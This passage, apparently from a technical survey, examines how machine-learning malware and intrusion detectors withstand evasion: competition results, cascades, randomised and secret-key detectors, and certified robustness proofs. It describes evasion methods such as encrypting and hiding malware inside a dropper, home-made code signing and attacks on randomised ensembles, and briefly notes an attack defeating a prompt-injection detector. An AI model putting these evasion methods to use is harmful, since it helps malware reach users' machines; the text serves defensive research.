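Five attackers took part. The organisers counted only working files that had evaded at least one of the three defences, and calculated each defence's relative evasion rate as the share of those files that had evaded it. The rate was 23% for PEberus, 58% for the runner-up and 94% for a baseline built on EMBER. The rates exclude files that all three defences stopped, so they rank the defences but overstate how often attempts succeeded.

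The 23% covers methods with very different results. An automated search that added content from benign programs to the malware got no files past PEberus. Signing the malware with home-made certificates worked for 18% of the files. One team got all 50 files through by encrypting the malware and hiding it inside another program that released it when run.

That last attack worked because every component of PEberus examined the file without running it. The components differed in their features, training data and methods, but encryption hid the malicious content from all of them, so they all missed the same 50 files. The monotonic model didn't help, because the attack removed evidence instead of adding content. Quiring and colleagues had left out analysis of running programs because of the five-second limit, and they recommend adding it. A designer who wants members to fail independently should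 therefore combine ones that use different kinds of evidence, because training models differently won't help if the bytes they all read hide the malicious content.

The competition was realistic in that the attackers were independent and had to deliver working malware, but it was not an especially severe test of PEberus. The most successful team made only 741 queries, about 15 per file, after practising on its own models. Quiring and colleagues judged that most attackers had relied on general expertise in hiding malware rather than systematically attacking a learned model, and expected more systematic attacks as detectors improved. Attackers in 2020 also had to do much of the rewriting and retesting by hand, work that agents now automate.

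### Cascades that let inputs leave early

Running every suspicious program would address the blind spot in PEberus but would be slow. Commercial products are thought to use cascades for this reason, although companies rarely publish their designs. According to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, matching signatures takes hundredths of a second and a static model takes fractions of a second, while running a program often takes several seconds. The static model in such a cascade can have two cut-offs. It labels files scoring above the upper one malicious and those below the lower one benign, and sends only the uncertain files in between to the slow stage.

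The lower cut-off creates an opening for attackers. If an attack brings 10% of malicious files below it, the whole system misses at least 10%, however good the later stages are. The attacker has to evade only the signatures and the static model, because the system never uses evidence from running the program. In the study's experiments, attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively and also slowed it down. Letting more files leave early saved computing time but gave attackers a wider range of scores to aim for. It also weakened the later models when they were trained only on files that earlier stages had passed on.

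A designer can prevent attackers from skipping the later stages of a cascade by letting early stages raise alarms but never clear a file. The cascade then gives the same protection as the any-alarm rule, but it saves time only on files that an early stage flags. Since nearly all files are benign, the slow stage would have to examine nearly everything. One compromise is to clear a file early only on evidence that attackers can't easily produce, such as an exact match with a known benign program.

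### DeepTrust

The cascade DeepTrust won the track for altered features in the 2025 Robust Android Malware Detection Competition. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised the competition to evaluate learned detectors as a first line of defence against deliberate evasion and the natural evolution of malware. In this track, the attacker could query the detector without limit, see its score and change up to 100 features per app. The detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Their false positive rate could not exceed 1%.

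DeepTrust contains two neural networks with the same architecture. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues made them dissimilar through training. Both learned from altered malware, but the first faced stronger attacks, with up to 100 changed features, and the second faced weaker ones, with up to 75. The first also learned from softened labels, each a half-and-half mixture of the true label and a random forest's estimate. DeepTrust then decides as follows:

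1. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, flag the app.
2. Otherwise, if the second network's score is at least 0.5, flag it.
3. Otherwise, if an auxiliary model trained on benign apps gives a score of at least 0.5, let the app through.
4. Otherwise, return to the first network and flag the app if its score is at least 0.5.

Under DeepTrust's rules, an app that scores below 0.5 on both networks gets through whatever the auxiliary model's score, so the attacker has only two networks to defeat. The rules therefore don't support Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues' argument that returning to the first network forces the attacker to adapt a third time. In effect, DeepTrust is an any-alarm ensemble in which the first network's threshold is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 0.78.

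The table shows its results, along with those of each network alone, the DREBIN detector and SecSVM, the hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights evenly:

| Detector | False positive rate | Malware caught, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| First network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
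| Second network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

With 100 changes, DeepTrust detected 19.9% of the malware, while SecSVM, the next-best entrant, detected 5.4%. DeepTrust's rate was 266% higher, but it still missed about four-fifths of the malware. Its false positive rate was also close to the permitted limit, while SecSVM's was less than half the limit, which may account for some of the difference in detection.

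Much of the robustness came from the first network, which did better than DeepTrust with 25 changes and worse with 50 or 100. With the threshold it used, the network exceeded the limit on false alarms, so it could not have competed alone. A fairer comparison would raise the threshold until the network met the limit.

A separate experiment shows more clearly what the cascade adds. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues built cascades from the same four pairs of networks that they had averaged, and these caught more malware than the better network of each pair in 11 of the 12 tests. For three of the four pairs, however, the cascade also raised more false alarms than either network alone. The largest gain in detection, from 31.4% to 40.1% with 25 changes, came with a rise in the false positive rate from 1.06% to 1.66%. The fourth pair is better evidence for the cascade, which caught 21.1% of malware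 with 50 changes, compared with 17.6% for the more robust network, and had a lower false positive rate, 1.20% compared with 1.56%. With 25 changes, the cascade caught slightly less malware than that network.

The networks may also differ less than the design suggests. In that experiment, the scores of the four specially trained networks correlated with those of the ordinary one at between 0.82 and 0.97. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues acknowledge that diversity was a by-product of the training and that they did not measure and optimise it directly.

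DeepTrust did far better when the attacker edited real apps, catching 77.7% of altered malware compared with 78.3% of unaltered malware. The best official entrant in that track caught 35.8% of altered malware. DeepTrust's rate was 117% higher, although the paper's introduction says 217%, which is the ratio of the two rates. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in this track, and the attacker did not know the model or its features. The result shows that DeepTrust withstands an uninformed attacker who changes up to 100 features, but an informed attacker who edits real apps could do better.

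Even the 19.9% may overstate DeepTrust's robustness, because the cascade can hide evasive inputs from an attacker's search without removing them. The attacker sees only the score of whichever network made the decision. Suppose that an edit lowers the first network's score from 0.80 to 0.75, and the second network then takes over and gives a score of 0.90. The edit was a step towards evasion, but a search that keeps only edits that lower the visible score would discard it. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues count this unpredictability as a strength. But their code is public, so an attacker could run both networks on a private copy and minimise the higher of the two scores, as He and colleagues did with their three detectors. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack built for the cascade. Until someone does, 19.9% is only an upper limit on the share of malware that DeepTrust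 would still detect against an attacker who can make 100 changes.

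## Random choices inside a detector

An ensemble that combines its members by a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same file, so an attacker with a copy can search it offline until some version passes. Some designers therefore make part of the detector random. Their methods differ in how long each random choice lasts:

- **Fresh randomness:** The detector makes a new random choice for every query, such as which of several models to run or what noise to add.
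- **A fixed secret:** The designer makes the random choice once, before deployment, and keeps it hidden.
- **Periodic replacement:** The designer swaps in a different detector at intervals, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

Only a fixed secret resembles a cryptographic key, because the detector keeps relying on it and an attacker who steals it can keep exploiting it. Fresh random numbers aren't worth stealing, because the detector never uses them again. Replacing the detector periodically can work even without secrecy, if finding an evasion takes longer than each detector stays in use.

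### A game with two detectors

Suppose two detectors both flag a malicious file. The attacker can produce a version *a* that evades only detector 1 and a version *b* that evades only detector 2, but no permitted version evades both. The attacker knows all this. Each detector also wrongly flags 1% of benign files, and they never flag the same ones.

| System | Evasion in one try | Evasion within ten tries | False positive rate |
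|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 alone | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Coin flip at each query | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Secret coin flip, made once | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| Any-alarm rule | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Against detector 1 alone, the attacker submits *a* and always succeeds. If the system chooses between the detectors by coin flip for each query, either version gets through half the time, and no other choice does better. But the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so an attacker who tries ten times almost always gets through at least once.

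Choosing the detector by a secret coin flip before deployment gives the same protection on the first try, but the attacker gets through by the second try at the latest. If the system flags *a*, the attacker knows that detector 2 is in use and submits *b*. Switching detectors every week wouldn't stop an attacker who can make two tries in a week, but it could catch the malware later if the defender rescans old files, because detector 2 flags the version that detector 1 let in.

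The any-alarm rule runs both detectors and stops every version, but doubles the false alarms. Rescanning with a fresh coin flip each time has a similar effect. A malicious file scanned n times raises no alarm with probability 0.5ⁿ, but the same is true of a benign file that one detector wrongly flags. Randomness therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

### Why the theorems don't conflict

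Much of the case for randomness comes from game theory. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move any input, malicious or benign, by a limited distance. In one version of the game, the attacker gains 1 for each error the classifier makes and loses λ, between 0 and 1, for each input altered. The paper proves that if neither side randomises, the game has no equilibrium, because once the attacker has chosen the best attack on a classifier, some other classifier does better against that attack.

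They also proved that a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier h₁. The mixture adds a second classifier, h₂, designed as the best response to the attack on h₁. It uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α, where α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ. These conditions show why the mixture works:

- An attack that fools only h₁ used to earn the attacker 1 − λ. It now earns α − λ, which is less.
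- An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α. That is less than the penalty λ, so the attack isn't worth making.

The result therefore depends on attackers facing a penalty. As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1, and the guaranteed advantage disappears. Pinot and colleagues' penalty can represent computing resources or the risk of exposure, and automation reduces at least the first.

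Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty and let both sides randomise. They assumed a given set of classifiers and a bounded measure of error that meets a mild continuity condition. Under these assumptions, the lowest error rate that the defender can guarantee equals the highest that the attacker can force, so it doesn't matter which side commits to its mixed strategy first. The two sides can also always find strategies as close as desired to an equilibrium. In the paper's worked example, an attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong every time, but if the defender picks between them by coin flip, the attacker can cause errors only 75% of the time.

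In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) showed that whether randomness helps depends on which deterministic classifiers it is compared with. A mixture can beat every classifier in the set it draws from. But for any randomised classifier with two possible labels, some deterministic classifier, perhaps outside that set, does at least as well.

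Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised detector flags x. For any number u between 0 and 1, a deterministic detector can flag x when h(x) > u. For a given malicious file, let m be the lowest value of h among its permitted versions. An attacker who submits the version with that value evades the randomised detector with probability 1 − m. The deterministic detector misses the same version when m ≤ u, which is true for a share 1 − m of the possible values of u. Averaged over all values of u, the deterministic detectors therefore have the same evasion rate and the same false positive rate as the randomised one. However the designer weighs these two kinds of error, at least one value of u must do at least as well as the average.

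In the two-detector game, values of u below one half produce the any-alarm rule, with 0% evasion and 2% false alarms. Higher values produce a rule that flags a file only if both detectors do, with 100% evasion and no false alarms. The averages are 50% evasion and 1% false alarms, the same as for the coin flip.

The same construction improves on the coin flip in Meunier and colleagues' example. One of the resulting rules gives every input the same label, so it is wrong 50% of the time, whatever the attacker does. A detector that labelled everything benign would be useless, which shows the danger of judging a detector by overall error rate.

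The theorems are therefore consistent. A coin flip can beat either detector used alone, but a fixed rule that combines them can do at least as well as the coin flip. Pinot and colleagues' penalty can favor randomness, because a random choice can make an attack too unlikely to succeed to justify the penalty. An attack that works on a deterministic classifier works every time, so it is always worth making when λ is below 1. The fixed rule may also need more computing, since finding h(x) can require running every member.

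The argument about thresholds assumes there are only two labels, which suits detectors. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies the less understood case of more than two labels.

### Randomised ensembles under a suitable attack

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two image classifiers. They trained the first on attacks against it, and the second on altered images that targeted the first. The system chose between them at random, picking the first 80% of the time. They tested the mixture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attack accounted for the random choice by following the average gradient of the two classifiers. The mixture's accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacks.

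Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this average gradient is a poor guide. They proved that, for linear classifiers, following it amounts to attacking a blend of the ensemble's members, which may not resemble any of them. Suppose an ensemble has two classifiers, and moving an input far enough to the left fools one, while moving it far enough upwards fools the other. The average gradient points diagonally, so the attack may use up its permitted distance without fooling either.

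Their own attack, ARC, considers the members one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most. It looks for a change that fools that member and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for five network designs, with mixtures trained by Pinot and colleagues' method:

| Network | Single classifier | Mixture, average-gradient attack | Mixture, ARC |
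|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Under ARC, every mixture was less robust than the single classifier, and the best policy was to always use the first classifier. Giving the average-gradient attack more computing power would not have exposed the problem, since the attack did slightly worse with ten random restarts than with none.

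A second experiment used three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each one correctly labelled about 87% of the images altered to fool another. Choosing among the three at random gave an accuracy of 43% under the average-gradient attack but only 15% under ARC. If no altered image could fool more than one classifier, the accuracy would have been about 67%, but ARC's images fooled about two and a half of the three on average. Images altered to fool one classifier rarely fooled another, but a search aimed at all three easily found weaknesses they shared.

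In a 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when a random choice can help. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can defeat each of two classifiers. Let d be the share on which the attacker can defeat either one, but never both with the same change. A coin flip beats the better classifier if and only if

d > |r₁ − r₂|,

and the attacker then succeeds at a rate of (r₁ + r₂ − d) / 2. No other weighting does better. In the two-detector game, r₁, r₂ and d all equal 1, which gives a rate of one half. For a less favourable case, suppose that a single version evades both detectors on 50% of malicious files, that a further 30% are like the file in the game, and that neither detector can be evaded on the rest. The attacker then succeeds on 80% of files against either detector alone, 65% against the coin flip and 50% against the any-alarm rule.

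If one classifier is more than twice as easy to defeat as the other, mixing the two can't help. For larger ensembles, the attacker's success rate can't exceed the rate against the worst member, as mentioned in the previous section. It also can't fall below the smallest value of rₖ/k, where rₖ is the success rate against the kth member, ordered from most to least robust. If the attacker can defeat every one of M detectors on every file, this lower limit is 1/M. Reducing the attacker's chance to one in a million per try would then take at least a million detectors, and no version of a file could evade more than one of them.

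Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, a method that trains each new classifier on attacks against the whole mixture. BARRE's gains held up under ARC but were modest. With ResNet-20, a mixture of five classifiers raised accuracy under attack from 42.0% to 47.4%. With ResNet-18, a mixture of four raised it from 48.7% to 52.1%. A deterministic ensemble that combined the outputs of four classifiers did about equally well but had to run all four each time. The advantage of the random choice was therefore that it required less computation, which could matter for a slow detector.

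### Trying the same input again

All of these accuracy figures give the attacker one random draw per input. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who simply submits the same input again. They called the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a detector draws fresh random numbers each time and flags a file with probability p, the chance that it catches all N submissions is pᴺ:

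| Detection probability per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Resubmitting an identical file to an ordinary detector achieves nothing. If a detector draws new random numbers for each submission, every submission is an independent attempt, so the attacker doesn't need to edit the file. If the designer instead draws the random numbers once and reuses them, the detector misses the same share of files on the first try, but resubmission doesn't increase that share. An attacker who edits the file may still find a version that passes.

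Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. They generated 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided them into groups to simulate repeated votes. The share of images classified correctly on every submission fell as submissions increased if each vote used fresh noise, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed constant if every vote used the same noise.

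Lucas and colleagues then tested whether fresh randomness makes up for this weakness by resisting stronger attacks. They compared three randomised defences with versions that used a fixed seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, and ran white-box gradient-based attacks on both. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more copies. For a defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, the results were almost identical.

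The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any changes the attacker made. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a fixed seed. Lucas and colleagues reasonably concluded that most of the robustness came from the noise removal, but the loss of 21 percentage points from fixing the seed is not negligible. When they cycled through several seeds in a fixed order, accuracy was 83% with two seeds and matched the accuracy with fresh noise with three.

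An attacker who knows the system could predict a cycle of three seeds, so unpredictability probably doesn't explain the recovery. More likely, the attack coped badly with noise that changed from one step to the next. If so, the 88% is partly the result of disrupting the attack's search, and an attack that accounted for all three noise patterns at once might do much better. All three defences protected image classifiers, so the size of these effects could differ for malware or text, but the formula pᴺ applies to any detector whose draws are independent.

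*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for making a randomised classifier deterministic. The designer fixes several random draws in advance, runs the classifier with each and takes a majority vote. If each draw independently has a 90% chance of flagging a malicious file, a vote over 11 draws has a 99.97% chance of flagging it. Because the draws are fixed, resubmitting the file can't change the outcome. But if each draw has less than a 50% chance of flagging the file, the vote will usually miss it, and if it does, it will also miss every resubmission.

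A designer could also compute the random draw from the file's contents and a secret key, so that identical files always receive the same answer. An attacker would then gain nothing by resubmitting the same file, but could get a new draw by changing one unused byte.

### Why a detector's secret is weaker than a key

With a good cipher, almost every guess at the key is wrong, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. An attacker facing a detector needs only a file that passes. Let q be the largest share of possible secrets under which a single version of the malware evades the detector. An attacker who submits that version without knowing the secret succeeds with probability q on the first try. In the two-detector game q is one half, while the chance of guessing a 128-bit cipher key is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

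A longer secret doesn't necessarily make q smaller. If a detector had billions of possible settings that all shared a blind spot, q would be 100%. The attack on Data Sentinel, the prompt-injection detector with a secret key, succeeded with text that let the model repeat the key as usual.

Periodic replacement has a similar weakness. It stops an evading file only if the new detector catches what the old one missed, which is less likely if the designer trains both on similar data with similar features. It also has to outpace the attacker, as ordinary updates do. Even if each weekly replacement defeats all earlier evasions, an attacker whose agents find a new evasion in three hours has working malware 98% of the time. Scheduled replacement has the advantage over ordinary updates that the defender doesn't have to find the malware first.

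### Two proposals from 2026

Researchers continue to propose random and secret detectors. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) presents RESSAP as a defence for fields such as fraud detection and cybersecurity. RESSAP trains ten classifiers on different subsets of the features. For each query, it picks about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their estimates. In the test, the attacker saw only labels and looked for evasive inputs by repeatedly halving the interval between a flagged point and an unflagged one.

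This attack succeeded every time against an ordinary classifier and 32.5% of the time against RESSAP. The rate was 35.6% without the random selection, so randomness accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the improvement. Choosing the features carefully mattered more, since the rate was 51.5% without that step. Randomness also slowed the attack. With random selection, the attack needed more queries than against the ordinary classifier for 78% of inputs, compared with 66% without it.

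Even these small benefits may arise only because the attack was poorly suited to a randomized detector. The halving method relies on each answer being correct, and one unlucky draw can send it in the wrong direction. An attacker who knew about the random selection could repeat each query and use the most common answer. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues don't report testing that strategy, or resubmitting a flagged input until it passes. They also don't test an attacker with a leaked copy of the ten classifiers, who could search offline for inputs that fool most combinations of them. Their data were 600 artificial examples with ten features, and they acknowledge that real applications may be more complex.

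*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a fixed secret to identify altered images. It rounds each pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret bit for that pixel determines whether it rounds up or down. With two-digit values, for example, 38 becomes either 37 or 41. The detector then finds the image's closest matches twice, once among the rounded images and once using an ordinary neural network, and compares the results. An attack should disturb the two sets of matches differently. On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished altered from unaltered images with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 standard attacks.

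Kaul and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew everything except the secret bits. These attackers guessed many sets of bits and looked for changes that would work well on average across them. This is the right strategy when attackers can evade a detector without knowing its secret, and it reduced the detector's accuracy to between 84% and 90% on three image datasets.

In both adaptive attacks, the attacker lacked the true bits and couldn't query the deployed detector. The results therefore don't show how much protection would remain after a leak, or whether an attacker could do better by learning from the detector's outputs. The defender should be able to recover from a leak by drawing new bits and recomputing the rounded reference images. It is harder to predict whether the bits would stay secret under repeated queries. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so guessing every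 bit is infeasible, but an attacker might need to learn only a few of them, or none.

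## Proofs that no permitted change evades the detector

A certificate proves that a detector is robust for one input and a stated set of changes, which a failed attack can't do. For a flagged malicious file x with permitted versions A(x), it proves that the score s(x′) stays at or above the threshold t for every x′ in A(x). The proof therefore covers every attack that stays within A(x), including those nobody has invented yet.

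Most certificates define A(x) as every version within some distance of the original. The largest distance for which the proof holds is the certificate's radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the detector labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. The certified true positive rate is the same share among malicious files only, so it is a better guide to evasion than certified accuracy, which also counts benign files.

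Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 malicious files, and 80 of those have a certified radius of at least 100 bytes. An attacker who can change up to 100 bytes can get at most 20 of the 100 past the detector. The real number may be smaller, because some uncertified files may have no evasive version either. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on robustness, and attacks give an upper limit.

### Three kinds of proof

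Exact verification solves evasion completely as a mathematical problem, either proving that no permitted edit evades the detector or producing a version of the input that does. Deterministic voting divides the input into pieces, has a classifier label each piece, and counts how many of these votes an edit could change. Probabilistic smoothing measures how often a classifier flags randomly altered copies of the input, then calculates how much an edit could change that rate. Because it uses a random sample of copies, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Voting and smoothing may also fail to certify a file even when no permitted edit to it would evade the detector. Monotonic detectors need none of these methods because their guarantee follows from the shape of the score function.

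Researchers developed smoothing for images. The standard method adds Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel. If a share p of the noisy copies receives the winning label, no change with a Euclidean length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.38.

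This works because a slightly brighter pixel means almost the same as the original. But bytes are symbols, and on an ordinary PC processor, changing the byte 116 to 117 can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal". Adding 0.07 to a byte doesn't produce a byte. Comparing files position by position also fails when their lengths differ, and one byte inserted at the start shifts everything after it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other.

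### Votes from the windows of a file

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DRSM*, cut each file into windows of equal size. The neural network MalConv labels each window separately, and the majority decides. Let m be the number of malicious votes and b the number of benign ones. The most an edit can do to one window is turn its malicious vote into a benign one, which reduces the margin m − b by 2. If an edit touches at most D windows, the margin is still at least m − b − 2D, so the file stays flagged when

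m − b > 2D.

A file with 16 malicious votes and 4 benign ones has a margin of 12, so the malicious votes stay in the majority up to D = 5, where the worst result is 11 to 9. At D = 6 the attacker could force a tie, which Saha and colleagues count as malicious. Overwriting a continuous block of p bytes affects at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows of w bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 512-byte windows, D = 5 therefore covers any block of up to 2,048 bytes, a fifth of this file.

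Appending content doesn't change the original votes, but each new window can add a benign vote. The same file is still classified as malicious after 11 appended windows, reaches a tie at 12 and passes as benign at 13. An attacker who can append without limit can outvote any number of malicious windows. A rule that flagged every file with at least ten malicious windows would prevent this, because appending can't remove a malicious vote, but large benign files would then cause more false alarms.

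Saha and colleagues read up to 2 MB of each file and tested between 4 and 24 windows. The table gives results on their test set, with certified accuracy for edits that touch at most two windows:

| Windows | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% |

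MalConv without windows reached 98.6% ordinary accuracy. Accuracy falls as the number of windows rises, because each window is smaller and contains less evidence. The certified figures aren't directly comparable, because D = 2 allows an edit of up to about 512 KB with four windows but only about 85 KB with 24. With four windows, a malicious file needs a unanimous vote to be certified, and a benign file can't be certified because its margin would have to exceed 4. Small files are also harder to certify, because windows that contain only padding have no vote. *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers* (Lee, 2025) developed a version that makes better use of small files and another that certifies edits too large for the first.

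The DRSM certificate covers only one continuous edit. An attacker who can change a single byte in each of seven windows might defeat the 16-to-4 vote, even though overwriting 2,048 adjacent bytes could not. Saha and colleagues also tested attacks outside this limit, including one that moves pieces of code around a program. That attack evaded ordinary MalConv on 89.5% of files and the voting detectors on 1% to 42%, depending on the number of windows. But these attacks targeted the classifier behind the votes, and they acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attacker who tries to alter every window.

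Saha and colleagues include insertions in their threat model, but bytes inserted near the start of a file shift everything after them and can change every later window. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) pad the headers and each section of a program to a whole number of windows, so that content added in one section leaves the windows of the other sections unchanged.

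They tested the method on Windows programs of up to 1 MB. With a newer version of MalConv and windows of 1,024 bytes, ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, and certified accuracy depended on the size of the edit as follows:

| Edit as a share of the original file | Overwritten content | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 89.2% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 80.9% | 92.9% |
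| 40% | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 0% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Insertions are easier to withstand because a new benign window reduces the margin by one vote, while an overwritten malicious window reduces it by two. Gibert and colleagues therefore require a margin of only ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 for p inserted bytes. This is one vote too few when the new bytes fill a partly empty window and spill into new ones. The partly empty window may then change from malicious to benign, which reduces the margin by two votes instead of the one that the formula allows. The error affects only files that just meet the required margin. Certified accuracy reaches zero when the inserted content is as large as the original file, as the 16-to-4 example would suggest.

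### Deleting bytes at random

Huang and colleagues' RS-Del covers a small number of edits anywhere in the file. It makes many copies of the file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability q. A version of MalConv trained on files with bytes deleted this way labels each copy, and the file's score is the share of copies it flags.

Suppose that an attacker alters r bytes, and apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered file. With probability qʳ, the deletions remove all r altered bytes. The two thinned copies are then identical, so they receive the same label. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − qʳ, can receive different labels, and therefore

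s(x′) ≥ s(x) − (1 − qʳ).

The argument extends to insertions and deletions because the thinned copies match whenever the random deletions remove every byte that one file has and the other lacks. Huang and colleagues give a longer proof of the same bound, using the longest sequence of bytes that the two files share.

With q = 0.97, a score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is 11 bytes. Eleven edits leave a score of at least 0.515, but twelve could reduce it to 0.494. Even a perfect score of 1 would give a radius of only 22. If the attacker can only insert bytes, the bound improves to s(x′) ≥ qʳ × s(x), because the random deletions remove all the inserted bytes with probability qʳ, independently of which other bytes they remove. This raises the radius in the example from 11 to 15.

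Nobody can calculate the exact score of a normal-sized file because it has too many possible thinned copies. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to find a lower limit on the score with 95% confidence. The certificate applies to the exact score, so a detector that estimates the score from fresh copies at each scan can still get a borderline file wrong, which gives an attacker a reason to resubmit it.

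These are the results on the first of two collections of Windows programs, at a false positive rate of 0.5%:

| Share of bytes deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Median radius, bytes | Largest possible radius, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

With 99.5% of bytes deleted, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. It must be zero beyond 138 bytes, because even a unanimous vote can't certify a larger radius. The median radius was about 0.06% of the file's size. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector works on such thin copies because some signals, such as byte frequencies, survive heavy deletion. The vote also draws on 1,000 copies, which together cover nearly the whole file.

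The second collection came from a live feed of files submitted to VirusTotal. Accuracy on it dropped more, from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% of bytes deleted and to 86.9% with 99% deleted.

A designer can increase the radius for malware by giving up protection for benign files, which attackers seldom want flagged. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of copies needed to flag a file from 50% to 5%, and made the underlying classifier stricter to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for benign files. The share of malware missed without an attack hardly changed.

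Gibert and colleagues compared their windows with RS-Del by adding 10,000 bytes of adversarial content to 500 malicious files. Their MalConv detector still caught 95.8% of the files, with 95.4% certified, while RS-Del caught 73.8%. However, they report deleting only 3% of bytes in RS-Del, whereas Huang and colleagues, who designed it, deleted 97% in their own tests against attacks. At 3%, RS-Del's bound can't certify a file against even one changed byte, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well RS-Del works when used as intended.

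### Solving the attacker's problem exactly

For some detectors, including tree-based ones, a solver can determine exactly whether any permitted change brings the score below the detection threshold. A tree-based detector's score changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off, so a mixed-integer program can represent each comparison with a cut-off as a yes-or-no variable and the attacker's limits as constraints.

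In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used this method on two network intrusion detectors, a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300. Each network connection had 82 features. The attacker could change 42 of them, such as packet size and timing, while the rest, such as the server's responses, stayed fixed. The largest budget allowed a typical feature to rise or fall about fivefold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the solver certified at least 98.8% of attack connections for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Across all runs, it found 55 evasions and left 49 cases undecided.

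Zaro had not expected the trees to withstand the attack so well. They may have done so because many of their decisions depend on features that the attacker can't change, though he did not test this. If so, those features protected the trees in a similar way to how conserved features protected the PDF detectors.

The same two types of detector did much worse on new kinds of attack. Zaro retrained them with each of six attack families left out in turn, then measured how much of the missing family they caught. On average, the random forest caught 76.2% and XGBoost 40.2%. XGBoost flagged 10% of port scans, which look for open services on a machine, and 4% of password-guessing attacks. A certificate covers altered versions of an attack that the detector already catches, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch an attack with quite different features.

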